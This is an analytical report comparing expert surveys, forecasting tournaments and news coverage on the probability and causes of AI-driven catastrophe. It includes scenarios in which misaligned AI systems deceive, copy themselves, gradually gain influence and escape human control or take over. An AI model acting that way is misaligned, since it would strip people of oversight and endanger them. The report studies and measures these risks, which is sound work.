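The slow scenario specifies only the state of AI in 2030. AI could still overtake humans in 2040 or 2060, and part of the 2% for 2100 presumably reflects that possibility. The gap between the two rows therefore measures the effect of getting powerful AI early, which is smaller than the effect of getting it at all.

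With rapid progress, the medians imply a risk of about 0.2% a year until 2050 and 0.1% a year for the rest of the century. The experts seem to regard the years before 2050 as the most dangerous, perhaps because they expect a world that survives them to have learned how to control AI. These rates are rough, since the medians for 2050 and 2100 may come from different people.

Calculating one overall probability requires knowing how likely each scenario is, and LEAP doesn't quite provide that. Its question asked panellists to predict how the panel itself would describe the world in 2030. The average expert expected 23% of panellists to choose "rapid" progress and 28% to choose "slow". Murphy and colleagues initially reported these figures as the chances of rapid and slow progress, and the Forecasting Research Institute corrected its description after readers pointed out the mistake. Someone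 who is sure that 23 out of 100 panellists will choose "rapid" may still think there is almost no chance that a majority will. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* objects that the question has only three options, slow, moderate and rapid, so a person who finds none of them plausible must still pick one.

If we use the 23% and 28% as weights anyway, and assume that the risk under moderate progress is about halfway between the other two, the overall chance of losing a tenth of humanity to AI by 2100 is 5% or 6%. The weights date from 2025, and a reader who now thinks rapid progress is more likely would raise the estimate towards 10%.

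LEAP also asked about catastrophes of the same size from any cause, including war and disease. With rapid AI progress, the median expert put the chance of one by 2100 at 15%. The institute divided each person's estimate for AI by their estimate for all causes. AI's median share was 67% with rapid progress and about 30% with slow progress. Experts who gave AI a high share argued that it would become involved in every other kind of catastrophe, so a war or pandemic without AI was hard to imagine. Others thought the older dangers were large even without AI.

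Some of the harms in the survey are not measured in deaths. Experts gave a roughly 25% chance that, if AI progress is rapid, two of the eight democracies among the world's ten largest economies will have become authoritarian by 2040. They thought this outcome far more likely than the death of a tenth of humanity. They also expected the cybercrime losses Americans report to the FBI to rise from $21 billion in 2025 to $70 billion in 2031 if progress is rapid, or $46 billion if it is slow.

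### What the 2022 tournament found

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) is now mainly of historical interest because its 169 participants stopped revising their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The roughly 30 AI experts among them gave a 12% chance that AI would kill over a tenth of humanity by 2100 and a 3% chance that it would cause extinction. The superforecasters gave 2.13% and 0.38%, about a sixth and an eighth of the experts' figures.

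Experts and superforecasters agreed more about other dangers than about AI. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, the research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, said that experts of every kind put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 20%, while superforecasters put it at 9%. For extinction, the figures were 6% and 1%. Karger warned that nobody knows how to elicit very small probabilities well, so all of these figures could be too high or too low.

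Over the tournament's four stages, participants made individual forecasts, then worked in teams, exchanged arguments and revised their answers. The organisers used reciprocal scoring for distant dates, which rewards people for predicting what other skilled forecasters will say. They also gave cash prizes for written explanations that helped other participants forecast more accurately.

Karger and colleagues report that four months of discussion did not change either side's views by much. Individual answers also varied more than the medians suggest. Shendruk (2026) notes in *Stop trusting the extinction math* that estimates of the chance of extinction ranged from 0% to about 75% in nearly every group.

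The Forecasting Research Institute then tried again with 22 people chosen because they disagreed about AI risk. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the concerned group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptics put it at 0.12%. According to Karger, participants spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject and came to understand one another's arguments, but their estimates hardly converged. The organisers had hoped to find an event before 2030 that would settle the disagreement, but the best candidate would close only about one percentage point of the roughly 25-point gap between the groups' initial estimates.

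The groups did agree on two points. Both gave about a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans in at least 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. Over the next thousand years, the concerned group saw a 40% chance of extinction or another very bad outcome from AI, and the sceptics saw a 30% chance. Much of the dispute is therefore about timing, with the sceptics expecting roughly the same danger to arrive later. A reporter who calls one group believers and the other deniers misrepresents their views.

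LEAP replaced the XPT's small group of AI experts with more than 300 people whom the institute chose from defined lists, and it added enough economists and AI company staff to compare the groups. It surveys participants repeatedly, while the XPT stopped after one round of debate. It also separates slow from rapid progress, which the 2022 medians combined. But LEAP dropped the long discussions, so its participants put much less work into each answer.

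These changes make it hard to say whether experts have become more or less worried. The 2022 experts gave 12% without assuming rapid progress, while the 2026 experts gave 10% assuming it. The figure is probably lower because the institute asked different people, since four years of fast progress is unlikely to have reassured experts. About 42% of the XPT's experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, while people with ties to the movement had a 12% share after LEAP's weighting. These measures differ, but the gap is wide enough to matter. Track records can't settle which group to believe, because the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found no correlation between short-run accuracy and beliefs about existential risk.

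### The numbers in the headlines

Newspapers rarely quote these medians and usually quote a named person instead, such as Evan Hubinger. His estimate for human extinction, ">10% within the next decade", was unusually clear because it gave both a minimum probability and a time frame. News coverage almost immediately omitted or misstated the time frame. The headline of CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* left it out, and Shendruk gave the deadline as 2030 even though she had quoted him correctly a few lines earlier.

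Hubinger's 10% is for a worse and earlier outcome than the panel's 10% for 2100. If AI progresses rapidly, LEAP's medians imply about a 2% chance that AI will kill a tenth of humanity by 2036. In the XPT, AI experts thought extinction was about a quarter as likely as a catastrophe of that size. Applying that ratio to LEAP's 2% gives about a 0.5% chance of extinction, so Hubinger's estimate is at least twenty times higher than this rough reading of the panel. The calculation mixes two groups of experts and could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three, but his estimate would still be far above the median.

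In an interview quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), Dario Amodei gave "10% to 25%" as the chance that something goes "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization". He was including harm by people, organisations and states as well as by the AI itself. Shendruk lists the figure as a probability of extinction, but it could also cover outcomes that would leave survivors, such as a global dictatorship or a devastating war.

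In *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be "Dead or Enslaved" in One Year*, Wilkins (2026) quotes two estimates from a lecture given that November by Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Christiano spoke of "something like a coin flip of an AI takeover" if developers built AI as quickly and easily as they could. He also gave "maybe 20 percent" for the chance that within a year problems with misaligned AI would stop people from living normally, whether through death, enslavement or collateral damage. Wilkins opened his article by suggesting that a coin toss might be the best odds of avoiding a world-ending takeover over the next year or so. He attached the one-year deadline to the coin-flip estimate and left out its condition. Even the 20% estimate is much higher than LEAP's 1% by 2030, although it also covers disruption that would kill far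 fewer people.

Sources sometimes give different figures for the same person. Roman Yampolskiy's estimate is 99% in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), 99.9% in *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) and 99.99% in Axios, so the implied chance of survival ranges from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000. *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists Yann LeCun's estimate as under 0.01%, while Axios gave no number for him and quoted only his comparison with nuclear war.

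### Why a quotation is not a sample

The main problem is how people come to be quoted, and better definitions would not solve it. Survey organisers try to include people regardless of their views, while journalists look for people who are prominent, willing to give a number and likely to interest readers. An engineer who thinks the chance of doom is 1% has little reason to announce it, and few outlets would report it.

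Suppose, for example, that 900 of 1,000 experts give a 2% chance of catastrophe and 100 give 50%, and that each worried expert is twenty times as likely to appear in the news as each calm one. About 69% of the experts in the news would then be those who give 50%. Readers may conclude that experts think catastrophe is as likely as not, even though nine in ten think it very unlikely and no journalist has misquoted anyone.

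*The AI Risk Spectrum* gives the estimates of eleven well-known people, including Yampolskiy, LeCun, Hinton and Amodei. Their median is 20%, taking the midpoint of each range. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025, updated since) reports that in March 2026, users of the forecasting site Metaculus put the chance of human extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 5%, with AI accounting for about 3 percentage points. The comparison is imperfect because the eleven people were not all estimating extinction, but famous people's estimates are a poor guide to what a wider group thinks.

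Audiences can also be self-selected. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed people who came to an event at Harvard. Before the event, their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment was in the 40–60% range. AI researchers answering a similar question in 2023 had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. Self-selection may not explain the whole gap, because the Harvard question added the condition that AI development would continue unimpeded, and AI had advanced since 2023. It is still a good reason not to treat a lecture audience, or the guests on a television programme, as representative of a wider group.

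Medians hide minority views. In the made-up example, the median is 2% but the mean is 6.8%, because a tenth of the experts are very worried. Quoting one of them can be useful to readers if the article also includes the expert's reasons and how common the view is. Such an expert may also know something that the panel does not, especially about a company's unreleased systems. LEAP could easily miss such knowledge, because employees of leading AI companies were the hardest group for it to recruit in proportion.

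Experts can be worried about an AI catastrophe even if their median estimate of its probability is low. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI. Someone who puts the risk of disaster at 5% could reasonably take that position, just as most people would refuse to board an aircraft with a 5% chance of crashing.

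Shendruk rejects the panels' estimates as well as the pundits'. She calls a p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign" and argues that taking the median of many hunches only produces another one. She also says that nothing since 2022 has matched the XPT's scale, but LEAP had asked a much larger panel about AI catastrophe three months before she wrote. Her main objection is harder to answer, because the median estimate can be wrong about the risk however carefully researchers collect it. It can still accurately describe what the panel believes, though, so the surveys are good evidence against a headline implying that experts in general expect AI to kill everyone within ten years.

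## Which causes of catastrophe do they rank highest?

Experts rank the causes differently depending on the size of the disaster. For an event that kills at least 50 people, they mostly expect cyberattacks or errors in critical infrastructure. For harm on the scale of a million deaths, they give the highest probabilities to AI systems with dangerous capabilities and to people using AI for weapons and cyberattacks. Specialists who considered human extinction, or a comparably permanent catastrophe, put about half of the probability on AI systems taking control from humans. AI researchers ranked misinformation first when a survey asked how much concern each danger deserves, but it doesn't come first in any of these rankings by probability.

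### Who rated what

The most detailed ranking comes from the Delphi study that Saeri and colleagues ran at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Queensland. Its 272 experts came from 37 countries. About 45% worked at universities, 24% at other research organisations, and only nine people at companies that build the most advanced AI. To qualify, they needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial publications on AI risk and governance. Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the study and reviewed its design, but had no influence on the analysis.

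Experts rated only the risks in their own fields, so the ranking compares the opinions of different, partly overlapping groups. If specialists in one field are gloomier than those in another, their risk will rank higher. The groups ranged from 34 experts for environmental harm to 163 for AI systems whose decisions nobody can explain. Dangerous capabilities had 120, weapons and cyberattacks 84, and competitive dynamics (companies or states racing to build AI) 68. In the smallest group, one person who moved all 100 points to "catastrophic" could raise the average by almost three percentage points.

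The severity scale covered ten kinds of harm. Three of them show how it worked:

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | Minor injuries at most | Under $10,000 | Minor violations at most |
| Minor | Severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference |
| Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
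| Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
| Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more | Global democratic collapse or permanent authoritarian rule |

MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the study, says experts were told to use the highest level that applied when a risk could cause several kinds of harm. A risk therefore counted as a catastrophe if it reached the bottom row in just one column, even if it killed no one.

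The scale had a gap between $10 billion and $100 billion. Saeri and colleagues first set the catastrophic threshold at $10 billion, but they raised it after a pilot test because some of the risks already cause more damage than that every year. The scale also did not cover harm to AI systems themselves, although "AI welfare" was one of the 24 risks. Experts interpreted that question in different ways, and the researchers left it out of their charts.

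A catastrophe didn't have to be a single event either, because experts estimated how likely a given risk was to cause each level of harm over five years. One expert counted the combined losses from many ordinary frauds as a catastrophe, writing that AI scams "already exceed the catastrophic threshold of $20b per year", apparently after dividing $100 billion by five.

In LEAP forecasts reported by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert expects Americans to report cybercrime losses of $25 billion in 2026, $35 billion in 2028 and $46 billion in 2031, even if AI progresses slowly. Assuming steady growth between those years, losses would total about $170 billion for 2026 to 2030. If AI were responsible for three-fifths of that, the losses it caused would pass the Delphi study's financial threshold without any spectacular attack.

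### The leading risks

Each expert considered two scenarios. In "business as usual", organisations and governments continue their existing practices without adding measures against AI risks. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make reasonable and cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks. Saeri and colleagues kept the second description short to avoid steering the answers, so one expert may have imagined a few extra safety tests and another a powerful new regulator.

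The table gives the average probability of catastrophe between late 2025 and late 2030 for six prominent risks.

| Risk | Business as usual | 95% confidence interval | With mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | 11% |
| Misalignment | about 17% | – | 9% |
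| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% | 5–10% |

"Dangerous capabilities" include deception, hacking, weapons design and self-copying, however the harm comes about, while "weapons and cyberattacks" covers only deliberate attacks by people. "Misalignment" means that an AI system acts against the goals or values of the people it should serve. "False information" covers errors that AI spreads inadvertently, and propaganda campaigns have a separate category.

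Under business as usual, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophe. The confidence intervals show how much the averages might change with a different sample of similar experts. They don't measure how wrong experts as a group might be, but they are still wide enough to make the order at the top uncertain. The 4.9-percentage-point gap between dangerous capabilities and competitive dynamics could easily be due to chance. The 8.7-point gap between dangerous capabilities and false information is harder to attribute to chance, since it is about two and a half times its standard error if we treat the two groups of experts as independent.

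Saeri and colleagues name five of these risks as the most severe, leaving out misalignment. But they ranked the risks by mean severity on the five-point scale, and the top five scores range only from 3.44 to 3.49. False information ranks seventh at best by probability of catastrophe, because misalignment and governance failure (about 14%) are also ahead of it. It is among the five because of harm that experts consider serious but not catastrophic.

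News coverage left out this distinction. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* reported that the same five "stood out with higher probabilities" and did not list misalignment as a separate risk. The article opened with a one-in-five chance that AI would become able to make weapons or do harm "that could kill millions". Some of that probability is for huge financial losses or damage to institutions rather than mass deaths, and the share can't be determined from the study.

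In their written comments, the experts gave very different accounts of how a catastrophe would happen. On misalignment, one expected AI systems in 2030 to complete software tasks that take a person 40 to 80 hours, which would let a misaligned system carry out long attacks on critical infrastructure. Another expected many narrow systems to do limited economic and social damage, and so put less probability on the extremes. Others doubted that AI systems have goals at all. On power centralisation, one pointed out that the ten largest companies in the S&P 500 share index, most of them AI companies, made up 38% of its value. This category covers both dictatorship and an unfair division of profits, so its 18% is not the probability of an AI-enabled coup.

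Mitigations lowered the estimates for every risk, but five remained above 10%. The estimates were 12% for dangerous capabilities, for weapons and cyberattacks, and for environmental harm, and 11% for power centralisation and for inequality and unemployment. These figures are too close to rank, and the one for environmental harm comes from the smallest group of experts.

The estimated probability for competitive dynamics fell by more than half, from 16.6% to 7%. One expert thought simple cooperation could reduce competition between developers, for example if they jointly owned an insurance company and used it to police one another. The experts were less hopeful about power centralisation, and one argued that the companies developing AI are also best placed to capture its benefits. Large reductions don't prove that a risk is easy to control, though, because risks with higher starting probabilities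 could fall by more.

The panel held general-purpose AI developers, governments, regulators and standards bodies mainly responsible for reducing most of the risks. It considered users and the wider public the most vulnerable.

### Why the 24 figures cannot be added

The experts put 18 risks at 10% or more and the other six at 5% or more, so the probabilities add up to at least 210%. This means that they expect catastrophes in an average of at least 2.1 categories, though a single catastrophe can belong to several. The sum is not the chance that AI causes a catastrophe, which cannot exceed 100%.

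Suppose no law requires a company to test its AI system before release, and the company releases it too early because a rival is about to release its own. A terrorist then uses the system to design a virus that kills two million people. That one epidemic could count under weapons and cyberattacks, dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics and governance failure.

The chance that at least one of several events happens is no lower than the largest of their probabilities and no higher than their sum. For the two risks "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks", that range is 21.5% to 42.5%. If the two were independent, the chance would be 1 − (0.785 × 0.790), or 38%. For all 24 risks, the range is 21.5% to 100%. If all 24 were independent, the chance would be at least 89%, but risks that cause one another are clearly not independent. Saeri and colleagues didn't ask for a combined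 probability, and they warn against inferring a high one from their results.

Experts also disagreed about how to count a risk that causes harm by leading to other risks. One put the chance of a catastrophe from governance failure at 40% because it leads to racing and unsafe releases. Another rated the lack of transparency in AI systems low, reasoning that its harms should be counted under the risks it leads to. Both methods are reasonable, but they give opposite results for the same kind of risk. The rankings of competitive dynamics and governance failure are therefore less informative about the danger than those of weapons or misalignment.

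### Smaller disasters have different causes

LEAP's panel ranked the causes differently when the Forecasting Research Institute asked about an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. Forecasters most often expected it to come from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, or from cyberattacks. Autonomous or AI-assisted military systems came next, followed by transport accidents and people deliberately using AI as a weapon.

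Deliberate weaponisation is thus near the bottom of LEAP's list, although weapons and cyberattacks are near the top of the Delphi study's. LEAP's lower threshold probably explains much of the difference, because accidents are the likelier cause of small disasters and attacks account for more of the very large ones. AI will be running in many power grids and hospital networks, where a fault could kill 50 people. It is much harder to see how a fault would kill a million. A biological weapon could, but only if someone has the intention, the materials and enough skill.

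The categories also differ. The Delphi study combined cyberattacks with weapons, so its 21.0% could come mainly from the kind of attack that LEAP's forecasters also ranked first. Infrastructure errors fall mostly under the Delphi study's "lack of capability or robustness" category, which was not among its top five by severity.

The probabilities are harder to reconcile than the rankings. LEAP's medians imply about a 16% chance that any AI-driven event will pass the lower threshold by 2031. Experts in Saeri's Delphi study gave 21.5% to dangerous capabilities alone by 2030, even though the study's death threshold was far higher. The estimates differ partly because the Delphi study counted gradual and intangible harm. It also reported means, which a few very worried experts can raise, while LEAP reported medians.

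Users of the forecasting site Metaculus have been more pessimistic than LEAP. They gave an 80% chance that an AI malfunction would cause at least 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage before 2032, and a 40% chance that one would cause at least 1,000 deaths or $200 billion in damage. The second estimate is more than twice LEAP's 16%, even though the Metaculus question requires a larger disaster and excludes deliberate attacks. Saeri and colleagues cite the second question to support their claim that their results agree with forecasting platforms to within a factor of ten. The support is weak, because a factor of ten around 40% covers anything from 4% to 100%.

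### Epidemics, cyberattacks and lost democracies

Forecasts about one route to catastrophe avoid some of these problems because they specify what has to happen. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* is the largest study of AI and biological weapons. The institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters to estimate the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028.

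*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports that the median expert's baseline estimate was 0.3% a year. The estimate rose to 1.5% if large language models, the technology behind chatbots, gained several abilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems.

If the rates stay constant, these figures give a 1.5% chance of such an epidemic over five years without those abilities and 7.3% with them. Even the higher figure is about a third of the Delphi study's 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks. An epidemic that kills a million people must also be less likely than one that kills 100,000. Either the Delphi experts were much more worried about epidemics, or most of their 21.0% came from cyberattacks, autonomous weapons and other threats.

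*Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a paper from the British AI policy research organisation GovAI, considers the narrower case of a lone attacker. The paper's model assumes that AI enables another 10% of people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering to make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helps them plan an attack. The yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker would then rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, adding an expected 12,000 deaths a year. Dividing those deaths by the increase in probability gives about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic, so the risk would come from rare events large enough to count as catastrophic in the Delphi study.

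Cyberattacks have a longer record to learn from. GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI Enabled Computer Worms* reports that individual hackers regularly released worms, programs that spread by copying themselves, between 1998 and 2005. Some worms infected tens of millions of computers. Better security made such attacks much harder, and states have carried out the recent major ones. GovAI expects many people to try again if AI lowers the skill required. This history may be one reason cyberattacks rank high in both the Delphi study and LEAP, since forecasters need only imagine AI bringing back an old threat.

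GovAI's *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?* argues that attacks causing $10 billion in damage look considerably easier than those causing $100 billion. The most capable states may already be able to carry out the larger kind, but the prospect of retaliation deters them outside active conflict. By the time AI let less skilled attackers do the same, it would probably have already created worse dangers elsewhere. A $100 billion attack on the grid is therefore a poor early warning of dangerous AI, and a $10 billion attack would be more useful.

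LEAP's question about democracy is the closest comparison for power centralisation. The roughly 25% chance that two of eight large democracies become authoritarian by 2040 applies only if AI progresses rapidly, and experts gave just a 5% chance to three or more. Without any assumption about AI's progress, the median expert expected the number of authoritarian states among the ten largest economies to stay about the same. These forecasts are hard to reconcile with the Delphi experts' 18% chance of catastrophe from power centralisation within five years, unless the Delphi experts were thinking largely of economic harm.

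### What could end humanity

The best-known ranking of the causes of existential catastrophe from AI comes from a 2021 survey of researchers in AI safety and governance. Of the 135 invited, 75 responded. They had to assume that AI had already caused an existential catastrophe, then divide 100% among five scenarios and an "other" option.

Three of the scenarios involved misaligned AI. In one, a single superintelligent system takes over. In another, many systems gradually gain influence and then escape control. In the third, AI pursues easily measured targets until people can no longer steer society towards what they value. The other two scenarios were deliberate misuse of AI and a war that AI makes worse.

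The median probability was between 10% and 12.5% for each named scenario and 20% for "other". Respondents disagreed strongly despite these similar medians. Each scenario received 70% or more from at least one respondent, while 77% of respondents gave at least one scenario 5% or less. Respondents also had low confidence in their estimates, with a median rating of 2 on a scale from 0 to 6. The superintelligence scenario seemed less likely to 69% of them than it had when they entered the field.

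The median respondent gave the three misalignment scenarios a combined 50%. This is evidence that specialists took loss of control seriously, but the choice of options may have affected the total. People tend to spread probability across the options they see, so misuse might have received more if the survey had listed biological weapons, cyberattacks and dictatorship separately.

Comparing the 2021 survey with the newer studies shows how the main causes change with the threshold:

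| Cause | 50 deaths or $100 billion (LEAP) | 1 million deaths, $100 billion or equivalent (Delphi study) | Existential catastrophe (2021 survey) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure errors | Joint first | Outside the top five by severity | No separate scenario |
| Cyberattacks | Joint first | 21.0%, combined with weapons | Part of misuse |
| Deliberate weaponisation | Below military systems | 21.0%, combined with cyberattacks | Misuse, 10–12.5% |
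| Misaligned AI | Not among the leading causes | About 17% | About 50% |

Respondents assumed a catastrophe had happened, and the last column gives the share they attributed to each cause, so its percentages can't be compared in size with the Delphi study's.

Superforecasters in the 2022 XPT also ranked AI above engineered pathogens. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* gives their median estimates for engineered pathogens, with or without AI, as 0.8% for a catastrophe as the tournament defined it and 0.01% for extinction. Their medians for AI were 2.13% and 0.38%. They considered AI almost three times as likely as engineered pathogens to cause a catastrophe, but 38 times as likely to cause extinction. A plausible reason for the larger gap on extinction is that a pandemic would leave survivors in isolated places, whereas a hostile AI system could keep looking for them.

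Biorisk experts' estimates dropped less, from 3% for a catastrophe to 1% for extinction. They also expected more biological attacks with at least 1,000 deaths than superforecasters did, but fewer with at least 100,000. Which group is more pessimistic can therefore depend on the number of deaths used as the threshold.

### Concern is not probability

Misinformation was the top concern in a 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had written AI research papers. Katja Grace and colleagues published the journal version, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, in 2025. More than half of respondents thought that each of six scenarios, including misinformation, authoritarian control and worsening inequality, deserved "substantial" or "extreme" concern.

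The survey dates from 2023, which is old for such a fast-moving field. AI Impacts, which runs it, published a reanalysis of the answers in December 2024 and an explanation of its methods in October 2025, but its list of posts from that time includes no newer edition.

Between 38% and 51% of the same researchers, depending on the question's wording, gave at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would lead to an outcome as bad as human extinction. A researcher can believe this and still be most concerned about misinformation, which is already happening and affects far more people today. Concern can also reflect how neglected a problem seems, or whether anyone can do something about it.

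The number of answers a survey allows also affects the ranking. Another survey asked AI researchers for the one thing that worried them most, and only 3% named existential risks. That figure excludes anyone who considers extinction the second most worrying danger. Even within the Delphi study, overreliance on AI ranked eighth when experts chose their three main concerns, but twentieth by severity.

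## How far apart are the two rankings on a common list of risks?

The seven domains of AI risk ranked in roughly the same order in American news up to 2024 as in later expert ratings. On a scale where 1 means the same order and −1 means the reverse, the rank correlation is 0.57 if each domain is represented by its highest-rated risk, and about 0.79 if it is represented by the average of its risks. AI system safety ranked higher among experts than in the news, while discrimination ranked lower. But the agreement disappears after an adjustment for the number of risks in each domain.

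These correlations were calculated for this report, since neither research team compared its ranking with the other's. The news ranking uses the American article counts from Allaham and colleagues. The expert ranking uses the Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues, in which a panel estimated the chance of catastrophe by 2030 under business as usual. The study defined catastrophe as more than 1 million deaths, at least $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something intangible.

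### The seven domains side by side

| Domain | US articles | Share | News rank | Highest-rated risk | Rank by highest | Average risk (partly assumed) | Rank by average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | 2,982 | 37% | 1 | At least 18.0% | 3 | 15.1% | 1 |
| Malicious actors and misuse | 2,484 | 31% | 2 | 21.0% | 2 | 14.3% | 2 |
| Discrimination and toxicity | 1,616 | 20% | 3 | Below about 18% | 6 | 11% | 6 |
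| AI system safety, failures and limitations | 1,604 | 20% | 4 | 21.5% | 1 | 13.8% | 3 |
| Misinformation | 1,560 | 20% | 5 | At least 12.8% | 4 | 11.9% | 4 |
| Privacy and security | 1,151 | 14% | 6 | Below about 18% | 6 | 11% | 6 |
| Human–computer interaction | 731 | 9% | 7 | Below about 18% | 6 | 11% | 6 |

Saeri and colleagues state business-as-usual probabilities for only seven of the 24 risks and show the rest in charts, but their results with mitigations put an upper limit on the missing values in four of the seven domains. With mitigations in place, only five risks stayed above 10%, all in the socioeconomic, misuse or AI system safety domains. The four largest reductions, between 8 and 10 percentage points, were also in those three domains. Every risk in the other four domains therefore ended at 10% or less and fell by less than about 8 points, so it must have started below about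 18%.

The same reasoning settles the top three places. Environmental harm ended at 12%, so it started below about 20%. It may have ranked above power centralisation (18.0%), but not above weapons and cyberattacks (21.0%).

The order of the other four domains is less certain. Misinformation ranks fourth because false information had a 12.8% chance of catastrophe and was among the five most severe risks overall. The other three tie for sixth, the average of fifth, sixth and seventh.

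The averages depend much more on assumptions. Environmental harm must lie between 12% and about 20%, and inequality and unemployment between 11% and about 19%, so the calculation uses the midpoints, 16% and 15%. Experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe, so nine of the remaining 15 risks must lie between 10% and 18%, and the other six between 5% and 10%. The calculation uses about 11% for all 15, the average of the midpoints of their ranges.

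Any common value from 5% to 12% would give the same order, but if the 15 risks differ greatly, almost any order is possible, including one that strongly conflicts with the news ranking. The ranking by average is therefore an illustration, while the top of the ranking by highest risk is based on published figures. Readers can check the assumed averages against the interactive charts in MIT's *Delphi findings*, which can show results by domain.

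### The arithmetic

Spearman's rank correlation uses the difference *d* between each domain's two ranks. For seven domains, it equals 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (7 × 48), or 1 − Σ*d*²/56.

The squared differences between the news ranks and the ranks by highest risk, in table order, are 4, 0, 9, 9, 1, 0 and 1. They add up to 24, which gives a correlation of 1 − 24/56 = 0.57. For the ranks by average, the squared differences are 0, 0, 9, 1, 1, 0 and 1, which add up to 12 and give a correlation of 0.79. Tied ranks make the formula slightly inaccurate, but correcting for them lowers these correlations by at most 0.04.

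The three domains in joint sixth place presumably have different probabilities. The first correlation could be from 0.39 to 0.68, depending on their true order. If misinformation's fourth place is also wrong, the range widens to 0.29–0.75.

The comparison also covers only seven items. Two random orderings of seven items would have a correlation of at least 0.57 about one time in ten, and at least 0.79 about one time in forty. The correlation of 0.57 is therefore weak evidence that journalists and experts share priorities. It is better evidence against the claim that news coverage reversed the experts' priorities, because a reversal would have produced a clearly negative correlation.

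### AI system safety and discrimination

AI system safety and discrimination account for 18 of the 24 points of squared difference. AI system safety came fourth in American news but first in the experts' ranking by highest risk, because it contains dangerous capabilities, the risk they gave the highest probability of catastrophe. News organisations reported socioeconomic harm almost twice as often as AI system safety.

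The size of this gap is uncertain because the experts' estimates for dangerous capabilities, for weapons and cyberattacks, and for power centralisation have wide, overlapping confidence intervals. The top three domains could therefore be in any order. The order used here happens to give the lowest correlation of the six possible orders. The highest, 0.79, comes from putting socioeconomic harm first and AI system safety third.

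The news ranking is just as sensitive to small changes, because only 12 articles separate discrimination from AI system safety. If GPT-4o, the language model that classified the articles, had labeled 13 more of the 7,983 as covering AI system safety, the two domains would have swapped places and the correlation would have risen from 0.57 to 0.75.

Discrimination ranks higher in the news partly because the Delphi figure covers only "catastrophic" harm, the most extreme category. One expert was certain that AI would do serious damage through unfair discrimination in hiring, credit and healthcare, but gave 70 of 100 points to "substantial" harm, 30 to "severe" and none to "catastrophic". That answer would count as zero in the ranking used here.

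Another expert described a formula for estimating kidney function that overestimates it in some groups of patients. These patients are then less likely to get a transplant, and the expert thought that dozens to hundreds might die each year as a result. Over five years, the total would be far below a million. The error would still justify many newspaper articles, especially as patients are unlikely to discover it themselves. The news gave discrimination more attention than its potential for catastrophe would suggest, but not necessarily too much.

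Allaham and colleagues compared the news with the published frameworks behind the MIT risk taxonomy. Misuse appeared in 71% of the frameworks and ranked third there, but second in the news. Misinformation appeared in 46% of the frameworks and ranked last of the seven domains, but it ranked higher in the news. The Delphi experts later put false information among their five most severe risks, so at least on this subject, the news was closer to the panel's opinion than the frameworks were.

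### Different stories under the same label

Broad domains can hide disagreement as well as create it. Misuse comes second in both rankings, so it adds nothing to the squared differences. But experts rated it highly because of weapons and cyberattacks, while the category also includes scams, cheating at school, deepfake pornography and propaganda. The rankings would still match on misuse if the news stories were about "woke" chatbots and fake celebrity videos while the experts were worried about malware and pandemics.

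Socioeconomic and environmental harm has the same problem. The domain covers both an article about a call centre replacing its staff with chatbots and an expert's fear that a few companies will become too powerful for any government to control. The highest published probabilities in the domain are 18.0% for power centralisation and 16.6% for competitive dynamics. The news totals don't separate these subjects from job losses, so the domain may rank first in the news mostly because of subjects the experts did not rank first.

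Environmental harm could be the most neglected risk. It appeared in only 1.9% of harm-reporting articles in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, the separate 27-country study by Allaham's team, while the Delphi experts gave it a 12% chance of causing catastrophe even with mitigations. Comparing whole domains hides this mismatch, because environmental harm is grouped with jobs and inequality in the domain that American journalists covered most. However, the 12% estimate comes from only 34 experts.

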